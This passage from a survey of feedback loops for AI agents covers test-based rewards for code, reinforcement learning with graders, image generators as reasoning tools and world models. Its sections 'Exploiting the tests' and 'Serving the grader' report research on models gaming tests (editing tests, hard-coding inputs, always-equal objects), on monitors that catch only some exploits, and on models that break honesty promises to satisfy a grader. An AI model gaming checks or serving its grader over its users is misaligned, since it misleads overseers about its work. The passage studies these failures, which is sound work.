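
| What the model received | Right programs | Wrong programs that passed the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | 201 of 465 (43%) | 12 of 264 (5%) |
| The description, then messages about failed tests | 310 of 465 (67%) | 50 of 155 (32%) |
| The description and all visible tests in advance | 316 of 465 (68%) | 73 of 149 (49%) |

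Both uses of the tests produced many more correct programs, but they also made the visible tests much worse at catching the programs that were still wrong. One would expect this if models fix the faults that the tests detect, since most of the remaining faults would be ones the tests miss. The same test set can therefore be a much weaker check on a model that has seen it than on one that hasn't.

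In one set of runs, the DeepSeek model was given all the visible tests in advance and wrote 55 programs for tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark. All 55 passed the visible tests, so the harness triggered no revisions. The results table implies that ten of the programs failed hidden tests, five on function and five on security, although the paper's text mentions only five. A larger repair budget would not have changed these programs.

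When a visible test did fail, feedback often helped. From the same 252 failed programs, short structured messages repaired 80 and spoiled none, while complete raw logs repaired 83 and spoiled three. In a direct comparison each format won six times and the other 453 cases were ties, so the wording of the message mattered far less than whether there was a failure to report. (With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

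Small models may fit their programs to particular tests more crudely. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026) were looking for energy-efficient ways to improve telescope software, and tested their system on HumanEval. Each model turned the task's examples into tests, ran its program and revised it once using the errors. The pass rate on a separate validation set rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for most models. For the Qwen models, the gain was about the same whether the researchers counted only the model's own tests or the validation set as well. For CodeLlama and CodeGemma, the two results differed considerably. After reading the programs, the researchers suspected that these models had written special code for specific tests, but they did not count the cases. In a variant where one model wrote the code and another repaired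 it, three rounds of repair did no better than one.

### Tests that models write

An agent often has to write its own tests, as the models in the radio-astronomy study did. Those models sometimes made up an example with a wrong expected answer, which could make a correct program look faulty. These examples caused about 20% of one Qwen model's remaining errors.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complicated Java functions. Of these tests, 90.0% compiled and 80.3% ran successfully, but only 72.1% were usable, because one of the test-writing tools often returned a placeholder that checks nothing. The unusable share was 13.4% for GPT-5.4 and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

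In 623 cases (4.4% of the total), the test ran but expected a value that the function did not return. Shi and colleagues counted these tests as wrong because they treated the existing function as correct. An agent that has just written both the function and the test can't assume this, so it has to decide which one to change. If wrong tests mean that right programs pass only with probability r, the share of accepted programs that are right becomes pr/(pr + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this share falls only from 81% when every right program passes to 77% when r = 0.8. The bigger problem is that the agent rejects a fifth of its right programs and may then break them while trying to repair them.

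The usable tests had consistent gaps. Where a function took a true-or-false input, the tests used each value more than 93% of the time on average. They used an empty input in 38.8% of the cases where one was possible, a missing (null) input in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Tests like these would probably miss that `median([])` crashes. Error-handling code was tested worst. When the researchers deleted the body of an error handler, the tests detected the change about one time in ten.

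The study gave models finished functions to test. But when one model writes both the program and its tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding of the task in both. A model that believes the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is 3 will write a test that expects 3, and for that mistake f is close to 1.

### From verdict to reward

So far the verdict has only decided whether to keep a program. Developers also use it to train models, through *reinforcement learning*, which changes a model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. With tests as the source of reward, a training step goes as follows:

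1. Give the model a programming task and sample a group of attempts.
2. Run the tests on each attempt. The reward might be 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests passed.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group.
4. Adjust the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *MURPHY* (2025) sets it out, an attempt u with reward r(u) gets the *advantage*

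A(u) = (r(u) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and the update pushes every token of the attempt up or down in proportion. The method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference version.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the group teaches the model nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula for the speed of learning that captures this:

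dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Reward rises quickly while attempts differ in quality and levels off as they become alike. With the constant fitted on a single run, predictions from this equation correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

A false pass earns the same reward as a right answer. On the harder task above, with p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, about two thirds of the programs that training reinforces are wrong. A false pass in ordinary use spoils one piece of work, but in training it also makes the model more likely to write the same kind of wrong program on later tasks, so false passes become more common.

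Keeping the reward tests out of the model's context gives only partial protection. Each update adds some information to the weights about what passes those tests. After thousands of updates, a model may have learned habits that satisfy the tests without having read them, so developers need other tests to find out what it has learned.

### Finer rewards than a single pass or fail

The simplest way to train a model on a whole repair session is to give every program in the session the reward of the last one. If the third program passes, the two failed programs before it also get full reward. If the last program fails, a nearly correct first attempt gets the same low reward as one that was far from correct.

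The method in *MURPHY* tries to credit the failures that led somewhere. The model writes several first attempts, and each one that fails goes back to it with the test output for several separate repairs. This produces a tree of programs. The training software then works backwards from the last repairs and raises the reward of an attempt whose repairs did well. It can do so in either of two ways:

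- The *maximum rule* gives an attempt its own reward or the best reward among its repairs, whichever is higher.
- The *mean rule* averages the attempt's own reward with the mean reward of its repairs, and can give the repairs less weight.

Suppose program A passes 40% of the tests, and its three repairs pass 100%, 40% and 10%. Program B passes 50%, and so do all its repairs. B scores higher before repair. The maximum rule gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5, so training favors A. The mean rule gives A 0.45 and B 0.5, so training still favors B.

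The researchers trained three small models on 1,000 problems and let them revise their programs at test time. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, the maximum rule with three attempts per task scored up to 6.2 points higher than the strongest rival method, which in most cases also trained on several rounds of feedback. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, with five attempts, the lead was 4.2 points. Scores on the first attempt changed little, so most of the benefit came from revision.

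OLMo-2-7B scored 52.2% on HumanEval with the maximum rule and 41.9% with the mean rule, while Qwen3-1.7B scored about the same with both. The maximum rule has a weakness when repairs are easy. Each failed program in these experiments got up to eight repairs. If each repair succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of failed programs will have at least one success and receive full credit, whether or not their failures were informative.

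The trees also require a lot of computation, since each task can produce 72 programs (eight first attempts and up to 64 repairs). Dropping groups of repairs with similar rewards before updating the weights cut the time per training step by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Another option is to test the parts of a program separately. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, had a strong model split known solutions into several functions and write tests for each. The model in training then filled in the functions itself. To judge one of its functions, the system inserted it into the known solution, so that faults elsewhere could not affect the result. Training raised the probability of functions that passed and lowered that of functions that failed, in addition to a label for the whole program. (The system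 collected and labelled its programs once, before training, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the model changes.)

On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 10.1%. Whole-program labels raised its score to 11.5%, and adding function labels raised it to 12.8%. The second gain amounts to two of the 148 tasks, from 17 solved to 19. Function labels beat whole-program labels in each of three repeated runs and raised the LiveCodeBench score from 11.6% to 12.7%, but the effect is small.

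The Qwen model's 11,440 training examples included 1,397 conflicts in which the whole program passed its tests although one of its functions failed its own. Many of these are probably false passes, where the original tests never reached the faulty case. When the researchers ignored the function labels in such conflicts, nearly all the benefit disappeared. To check that the labels identified real faults, they took failed programs and replaced the functions marked as wrong with correct ones. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions.

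Training on labels from another model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave worse results than training on labels from tests. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but on only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it labeled almost half of the passing functions as failing.

### Exploiting the tests

A model can pass tests without solving the task. For example, it could add the line `if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]: return 2.5` to the median function, or delete the failing test. If training rewards such a pass, it reinforces the trick along with everything else in the attempt. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four artificial environments with built-in loopholes, such as ways for a model to tamper with the reward or grade itself. Models trained in these environments often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

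*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures the habit in finished models by altering the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradict the written task. The one-off version changes one expected value. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so that no program can pass both without cheating. The models are instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass violates the instructions.

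GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks made from LiveCodeBench, which are short and involve a single file. The models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input, and returned objects that compare as equal to anything. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

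Models may exploit conflicting tests partly because they misunderstand what the user wants, since a failing test is also a kind of instruction. With loose prompts, GPT-5 and o3 exploited more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With a strict prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. But GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench was 54% even with the strict prompt, so misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation.

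The table gives the measured effect of several remedies on the conflicting tasks.

| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Exploited without it | Exploited with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
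| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of up to ten | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The option to stop worked well for the OpenAI models, probably because the normal loop gives an agent no other way to quit an impossible task. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The last row shows a drawback of feedback itself. Allowing more submissions raised honest success on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but it also gave models more chances to cheat after honest attempts had failed.

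Hiding the tests brought successful exploitation close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original problems because they had lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored the honest success rate and stopped models from editing the tests, but did not block the other three methods. Zhong and colleagues also had language models read the transcripts and look for exploits. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complex. All these figures are for models from 2025.

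### Serving the grader

Training always involves a *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's output. Instead of a set of tricks, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model, called a *reward-seeker*, is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves exactly like a model that does what they want.

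Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents about its grader and developers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and developers who value honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then follows its supposed grader, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

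The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A milder version of the experiment, about coding style, showed the same trend on average across 14 evaluations, though its strength varied a lot between them.

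Training on exploits strengthened the effect. The researchers also examined versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These models' behavior shifted by an average of 86 points towards whatever the documents said the grader preferred, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

In some transcripts, the model reasons explicitly about the grader. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. The researchers selected these transcripts as striking examples, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

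The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The two studies used different models with different training, so it is not yet clear which conditions produce reward-seeking.

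Several groups are using ideas from evolutionary biology to study which traits training makes more common. A trait can spread through a population because it tends to occur together with something that helps survival. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this in a small simulation where the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it was more frequent among high-quality actions, and rarer when it was less frequent among them. A trait could not spread if no sampled action displayed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

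*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training favors reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants. A trick that works on one type of task is reinforced only when that type comes up, whereas reward-seeking can be reinforced on every type. In the toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. This is awkward for developers, because variety is also a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

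Changing the reward can remove misbehavior that the grader can detect. The Beam report predicts how far a behavior will spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much extra reward it earns. This method accurately predicted how much a changed reward function would suppress misbehavior. Reward-seeking is harder to penalize, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the full reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the visible effects of reward-seeking may only teach the model what graders reward in those situations. They cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

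## Pictures from image generators and from rendered code

Tests work well when the right answer is a number or a piece of text. They are less useful for a floor plan, a chart or a set of cooking instructions, for which an agent may need to look at a picture. The agent can get one from an *image generator*, a model that produces or edits a picture from a written instruction, or from ordinary software that draws what a piece of code specifies. The drawing software shows what the code produces, whereas the image generator's picture is a guess shaped by its training.

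### Text-Image Prompting

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Procedural Planning via Dual Text-Image Prompting*, built an early system in which Stable Diffusion informs a planner. It writes illustrated instructions for people, on tasks such as making Szechuan chicken, in five steps:

1. A language model writes a plan in words.
2. For each step of the plan, the same model describes what a picture of that step should show.
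3. Stable Diffusion draws the scene from this description.
4. A captioning model, BLIP, describes the drawing in one sentence.
5. The language model receives its original plan and all the captions, and revises the plan.

The language model received only captions of the pictures. In one of the paper's examples, a plan for making a candy bouquet, the second step is to cut a foam block to shape. The language model added a pair of scissors to its scene description, Stable Diffusion drew them, BLIP included them in its caption, and the revised step was to cut the foam with scissors or a knife. The revised instruction is better, but the language model, not the image generator, had introduced the scissors.

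The next step of the plan was to push wooden skewers into the candy. BLIP described the drawing as "a group of toothbrushes sitting on top of a table", and the revised step was to insert the skewers "as if they were lollipops on top of a blue table". The model seems to have made up the color, since the caption did not mention one. In a margarita recipe, the revision moved the syrup from before the shaking to after it, although no caption mentioned syrup.

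Lu and colleagues used 1,000 household tasks from the website wikiHow and 1,000 recipes. For 200 tasks from each set, three crowdworkers per task compared Text-Image Prompting's illustrated plans with those of other systems. The most relevant of these systems used the same language model and Stable Diffusion but no feedback from the pictures. When asked which plan would better help someone finish the task, crowdworkers preferred Text-Image Prompting 61% of the time on household tasks and the other system 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. For recipes, the figures were 63% and 18%.

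These preferences are hard to interpret. The raters compared the system with six very different rivals on four criteria in both datasets, yet all 48 win rates fall between 59.6% and 64.8%. Two of the rivals used the original pictures from the source articles, and the raters preferred Stable Diffusion's pictures to those about as often as they preferred the system to the other rivals. Raters who looked closely would probably have distinguished more between the rivals. One automatic measure of how similar the text was in meaning to human-written instructions gave the same scores with and without the pictures, 0.67 for household tasks and 0.68 for recipes.

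Nobody carried out any of the plans, so no step could fail. If the foam in a plan was too small to hold the candy, Stable Diffusion would still draw a full bouquet, because it draws what is in the description and fills in the rest from its training.

### An image generator as a reasoning tool

*Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gave much newer models an image generator to call while they work on a question. The system, ReImagin, uses the ReAct loop, and each action is a short Python program that can crop pictures, overlay them or subtract one from another. The program can also call `generate_image`, which takes a written instruction and any pictures to edit and returns a new picture. The model then looks at this picture directly, with no caption in between.

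In one question, the agent gets a picture of toy vehicles seen from above and must name the shape of the brown object that a large brown airplane would hit if it moved forward. The agent prompts the generator to draw an arrow forward from the plane's nose. In the edited picture, the arrow ends at a brown minivan, and the agent answers "minivan".

The researchers used six tasks, each with its own useful kind of picture:

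- *Path tracing* (100 items) asks which letter each of four numbers connects to along dashed lines. The generator makes the lines solid.
- *Puzzle completion* (26 items) asks which of five pieces fits a gap. The generator helps to isolate the missing shape.
- *Occlusion counting* (100 items) asks how many objects there are when a black square hides some of them. The generator removes the square.
- *Collision prediction* (100 items) is the task with the toy vehicles.
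- *Spatial reasoning* (100 items) asks about the positions of things that appear in two different photographs of a room. The generator joins the views and draws a map from above.
- *Depth reasoning* (124 items) asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The generator draws a depth map, shaded by distance.

They tested three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, mostly with Google's Nano Banana Pro as the generator. They also ran each model on the tasks with no tools and with *Visual Sketchpad*, an earlier system with a fixed set of tools.

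*Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also used a loop of reasoning, acting and looking. For mathematical problems, its agent writes code that plots a function or adds a line to a geometry diagram. For photographs, it calls specialist vision models, such as ones that draw boxes around objects or estimate depth. With these sketches, GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the maximum flow through a network rose from 25.0% to 66.3%, and its accuracy on questions about small details in photographs rose from 66.0% to 80.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at telling whether a function was even or odd fell from 80.5% to 71.5%.

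Visual Sketchpad uses both exact pictures and estimates. Software draws the network diagram from an exact table of connections, so every line matches a connection in the table. Vision models estimate the depth maps and the boxes around objects. On the vision tasks, human reviewers judged 92.8% of GPT-4o's plans valid, and Hu and colleagues traced most of the errors to the vision models (a detector missing an object, for example) and to simple misreadings of pictures.

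ReImagin scored higher than both Visual Sketchpad and using no tools in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and language model. The largest differences were in path tracing, where GPT-5 scored 48.5% without tools, 41.7% with Visual Sketchpad and 73.5% with ReImagin. Visual Sketchpad lowered the score because none of its specialist models can redraw a dashed line as a solid one. It scored higher than ReImagin on depth estimation with Gemini and Qwen, probably because it includes a model built for that task.

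The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including two reduced versions of ReImagin. One version omits the worked examples that show the model what kind of picture to ask for. The other keeps the examples, but `generate_image` returns its input picture unchanged. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for counting, where they are percentage errors and lower is better.

| Task | No tools | Visual Sketchpad | ReImagin | No worked examples | Generator disabled |
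|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing | 71.5 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 77.5 |
| Puzzle completion | 37.2 | 38.5 | 42.3 | not tested | 36.5 |
| Occlusion counting (error) | 8.9 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Collision prediction | 60.3 | 65.0 | 69.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 52.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Depth reasoning | 91.7 | 99.2 | 94.6 | 90.3 | 92.7 |

Without the worked examples, Gemini did worse with the image generator than with no tools at all on counting, spatial reasoning and depth, and about the same on collisions. When a tool can draw anything, the model has to work out which drawing would help, and a bad choice puts a misleading picture in the context.

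Singhi and colleagues also let a model search for its own strategies. Over four rounds, it proposed 20 prompts for each task, using its scores and examples of its successes and failures to write the next ones. The search cost about $214 per task and recovered most of the benefit of the handwritten examples on four of the five tasks they tried. For path tracing, the model found a strategy that colored the lines as well as making them solid. It scored slightly lower than the handwritten one (87.3%) because the generator often got the colors wrong.

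An answer from ReImagin cost about $0.16 and took 76 seconds, compared with $0.01 and 38 seconds for Gemini without tools.

### Whether the pictures improve the answers

An image generator doesn't always draw what the agent asks for. In one case, the agent asked for a line through a motorcycle in the direction the motorcycle faced, and the generator drew the line at right angles to that direction. Singhi and colleagues checked 120 generated pictures by hand, about 20 per task, and found that 75% matched the agent's request. The agent's final answer was right 87% of the time when the picture matched the request and 43% of the time when it didn't.

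The audit alone can't show that bad pictures caused the extra wrong answers, because a cluttered scene may be hard both to draw and to reason about. Suppose the pictures had no effect, and 70% of questions were easy and 30% hard. Suppose also that the generator and the language model each succeeded on 95% of the easy questions, that the generator succeeded on 30% of the hard ones and the language model on 35%, and that their successes were independent within each group. Then about 76% of pictures would be faithful, and answers would be right 88% of the time with a faithful picture and 44% of the time otherwise. These results come from invented success rates, but they are almost the same as the measured figures. The researchers themselves describe the relationship as a correlation.

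The version with the generator disabled is better evidence, because its prompts, examples and other tools were identical. Its accuracy was lower on all six tasks. On path tracing it fell by 11.5 points, about two thirds of ReImagin's lead over no tools, and on collisions by 4.7 points, about half. The rest of the lead must come from something else, such as the ability to run code or the worked examples. The puzzle result means little, since the difference is only one or two puzzles out of 26. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the disabled version, because its worked examples still led the agent to rely on a new picture it couldn't get.

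The spatial task provides a second test. Maps of a room varied a lot from one attempt to the next, so the researchers had the generator draw ten per request and asked Gemini to choose the one most faithful to the instruction. Gemini answered 51.0% of the questions correctly with one map per request and 59.0% with the best of ten. Qwen's score rose from 42.0% to 54.3%, but Gemini chose Qwen's maps too, so some of that gain may reflect help from a stronger model. Better pictures probably caused the better answers, since only the choice of picture changed.

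Worse pictures also seem to cause worse answers. On the same task, Gemini scored 51.0% with a single generated map, while the version with the generator disabled scored 54.5%, so an unselected map was apparently worse than no map. Switching the generator to the open model FLUX.2 also lowered Gemini's accuracy on depth to 89.1%, below the 91.7% it reached with no tools.

This may seem odd, because the generator works from the same photographs as the agent and has no other information about the room. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) similarly argues that a model that both draws and reasons gains no additional insight from its drawings, because it cannot draw what it does not understand. This objection applies only partly to ReImagin, because its generator is a separate model that may be better than the language model at some visual operations. A picture can also help by making existing evidence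 easier to use. For example, solid lines are easier to follow than dashed ones.

When the agent has to count hidden objects, however, the generator has to continue the visible pattern, because the photograph doesn't show what is behind the black square. This gives the right count if the objects form a regular grid. If the grid has a gap behind the square, the generator will probably draw an object there, and the agent will count it.

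Other studies have found less benefit from generated pictures. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested several kinds of models, including ones that produce their own images, and found that no visual aid reliably beat reasoning in text alone. The models often failed to use pictures known to be correct. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) later compared each reasoner's results with and without a generated picture, and found that the two models that could both draw and reason gained on different tasks. ReImagin had the advantage of a strong separate generator and worked examples for each task, but its agents still misread some correct pictures. By the audit's percentages, about 12 of the 29 wrong answers came after a faithful picture.

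### Pictures rendered from code

*Rendering* means turning code into the picture it describes, as a browser does with a web page. The picture is a state report in the sense used earlier. If a program puts a chart's legend on top of its bars, the rendered chart shows it there, whether or not the model that wrote the program predicted the overlap.

It can be very hard to tell from code what picture it draws. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shark drawn in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents. From the code alone, GPT-4 identified the drawing as an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 identified it as a seagull. A model asked to remove the shark's teeth might delete its fins instead, and the program would still run without an error.

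*VCode* (2025) describes the usual repair loop for pictures. The model compares the rendered picture with a target, writes down the differences, and revises the code using those notes and the current rendering. *Learning Only with Images* (2025) shows such a loop on a pie chart whose target has one slice pulled out. The first program drew an ordinary pie. The second pulled out the slice and added a legend but used the wrong colors, and the third corrected the colors. All three programs ran, so no error message could have guided these repairs.

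*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the pictures contribute by comparing versions of an agent with and without them. Each of the 984 tasks asks for a desktop application that matches a set of screenshots, and Gemini 3 Flash writes the code. Gemini alone completed 21.7% of the tasks. The table shows the results of adding rounds of debugging. A model trained to compare layouts scores visual similarity from 0 to 1.

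| How the agent found faults | What it used to fix them | Tasks completed | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and running commands | Text | 24.8% | 0.519 |
| Operating the running application and viewing screenshots | A written description of the fault | 27.6% | 0.539 |
| Operating the running application and viewing screenshots | The description and a screenshot | 28.3% | 0.558 |

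The step from the first row to the second added two things at once, because the agent could now click buttons as well as see the screen. Many faults in an application appear only after a click, so the 2.9-point gain does not measure the value of the picture. Only the last step isolates a picture, and it gained 0.65 points, or about six tasks. (The paper also gives separate scores for clicks and colors, but in the second row these are identical, to two decimal places, to those of a rival coding agent in another table. This looks like a copying error, so the scores can't settle what clicking contributed.)

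The benefit of feedback varies in other comparisons. In *VisEditBench* (2026), which tests changes to chart code, removing a stage of feedback and refinement lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 68.0% to 59.9%, and from 62.9% to 41.4% when the task was to copy the style of another chart. In *SVRepair* (2026), an agent fixed 169 of 517 software bugs without visual feedback and 172 with it. Among the 162 submissions that triggered a round of visual feedback, it fixed eight with the feedback and none without. The total rose by only three, so the agent must have fixed five fewer of the other bugs, presumably by chance.

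So visual feedback helps most when the task is about how something looks, but a model may need to learn how to use it. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026), which studies vector drawings, reports that showing an off-the-shelf model its unfinished drawing is not enough. It trains models to choose each new piece of code by looking at the unfinished drawing.

### Judging a rendered picture

A rendered picture shows exactly what the code does, but a person or program still has to judge whether a requested change, such as removing teeth, was made. In an automated loop, another model usually does this.

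Reux and colleagues measured how often such judges are wrong. They took 100 requests to change TikZ drawings and let a model revise each drawing up to five times, stopping when a judge gave it full marks. Eight people then rated the results. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own drawings from the pictures, the human raters found 76% of those it gave full marks to be perfect, compared with 68% when it judged from the code alone. However, it gave full marks to only 82% of the perfect drawings when it used the pictures, compared with 97% when it used the code. When Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller model, judged its own drawings from the pictures, only 32% of those it accepted were perfect.

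Gemini got about 75 of the 100 drawings right at the first attempt. Feedback from its own visual judge added only about two more, partly because the judge passed some incorrect drawings and so ended the loop too soon. With a second judge, which compared each drawing with versions that people had already rated as perfect and returned only a score, Gemini got 85 right. Neither this second judge nor the true answers that stopped revision in the GPT-4 experiment are available in real use.

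Qwen began with only 20 to 24 drawings right and benefited more from advice, reaching between 33 and 36 with Gemini as the judge. Reux and colleagues also tried a fake judge that always replied that the change had not been made. This helped Qwen about as much as its own feedback did, but it made Gemini worse. The condition for useful revision from the first section explains why. At 75% accuracy, a model must fix its errors at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right answers to improve, while at 22% it can improve even if it spoils right answers at more than three times the rate at which it fixes errors.

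Accurate advice didn't always help either. In a sample of 138 revisions, Qwen often ignored the advice or made a change with no visible effect, such as adding a comment to the code. In the revisions that produced a perfect drawing, the advice specified every remaining fault and exactly how to fix it, and restated the original request.

### When the picture itself is the product

ReImagin uses a picture as evidence for an answer about something else, while in other work the picture is what the user wants. An image of a flamingo dancing in a rainforest can be wrong only by failing to match the request, whereas a map that puts the sink in the wrong place is false.

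In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which an image generator draws a first version and a second model, the critic, compares it with the request. The critic can accept the picture, send it for editing, return to the previous version or start again. For a picture of a flamingo, the critic's instruction was to make the bird more "animated", and the editor produced something like a cartoon. The critic then returned to the previous version and changed the instruction to spread wings.

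On requests that combined seven concepts, such as objects, colors and positions, the Qwen-Image generator satisfied every part 64.3% of the time with successive edits. Drawing many separate pictures and choosing the best, with the same number of calls to the image models, succeeded 49.6% of the time. A mixture of the two methods reached 66.5%.

Repair has a clearer advantage here than it had for most programs. One possible reason is that a new picture rarely gets every detail right at once. Suppose a request has seven details and the generator gets each one right half the time. A single picture then has a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven right, and 16 separate pictures have only a 12% chance of including a perfect one. If an editor could keep the right details and redraw the wrong ones with the same odds, one picture and three edits would get all seven right 64% of the time.

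*Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the instructions for image generators. The paper warns that a new instruction may fix one fault and introduce others, so the system generates the picture again and asks a judge whether the fault is gone, everything in the original request is still there, and anything new is wrong. It keeps the rewritten instruction as a training example only if the picture passes all three checks.

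The judge remains a source of error. In Jaiswal and colleagues' study, people agreed with the model that scored the final pictures on 83.4% of questions about them, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (85.3%). The critic inside the loop was a different, weaker model, and the study gives no error rate for it. Its quality clearly mattered, because changing only the critic moved the success rate on one set of requests between 66.3% and 74.0%.

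Critics and scoring models may also share blind spots, in which case the loop would raise scores without making pictures that people prefer. The researchers checked for this by showing people pairs of pictures for 150 requests. People preferred the refined picture to the best of the separate pictures 58.7% of the time, so they could see at least part of the improvement.

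## Predicting the result of an action before taking it

An agent can rerun a faulty program or redraw a bad picture as often as its budget allows, but some actions can't be undone. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved. The push is still legal, so the game reports without an error that the player and the box each moved one square. This report is accurate, but the agent receives it only after the push, when it can't reverse the mistake.

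Trials can also be slow, costly or dangerous. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that practises on real roads. In such cases an agent needs a forecast of what an action will do, and even an imperfect one can help a lot. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of ruining a puzzle at each of ten points. It gets through all ten 35% of the time. If it uses forecasts that identify four in five ruinous moves and never flag a good one, and chooses again whenever a move is flagged, its success rate rises to 80%.

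The forecast comes from a world model. An *imagined observation* is a world model's prediction, placed in the agent's context where a real observation would otherwise go. If W is the world model, o the latest real observation and a₁, a₂ two planned actions, the agent can look two steps ahead:

ô₁ = W(o, a₁), then ô₂ = W(ô₁, a₂)

The second prediction starts from the first, so it inherits any mistake in it.

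### Agima

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, in which a single model chooses the actions and draws their results. It builds on BAGEL, an open model that reads and produces both text and pictures. Given a picture of a Sokoban board, Agima writes a move, draws the board as it should look afterwards, and uses that drawing to choose the next move. Once Agima has chosen K moves, the harness carries them out in the real game and returns a picture of the actual board, from which the next round starts.

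Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples. The researchers took solved puzzles and inserted a picture of the resulting board after each move. The model learned to reproduce both, with the loss

L = L_text + λ·L_image

where L_text measures errors in the written moves and reasoning, L_image measures errors in the pictures, and λ sets their relative weight. These examples taught three patterns:

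- In a *linear rollout*, the model follows one sequence of moves and draws the board after each.
- In *counterfactual branching*, it pauses at some step, tries a different move, draws the result, rejects it, and returns to the main plan.
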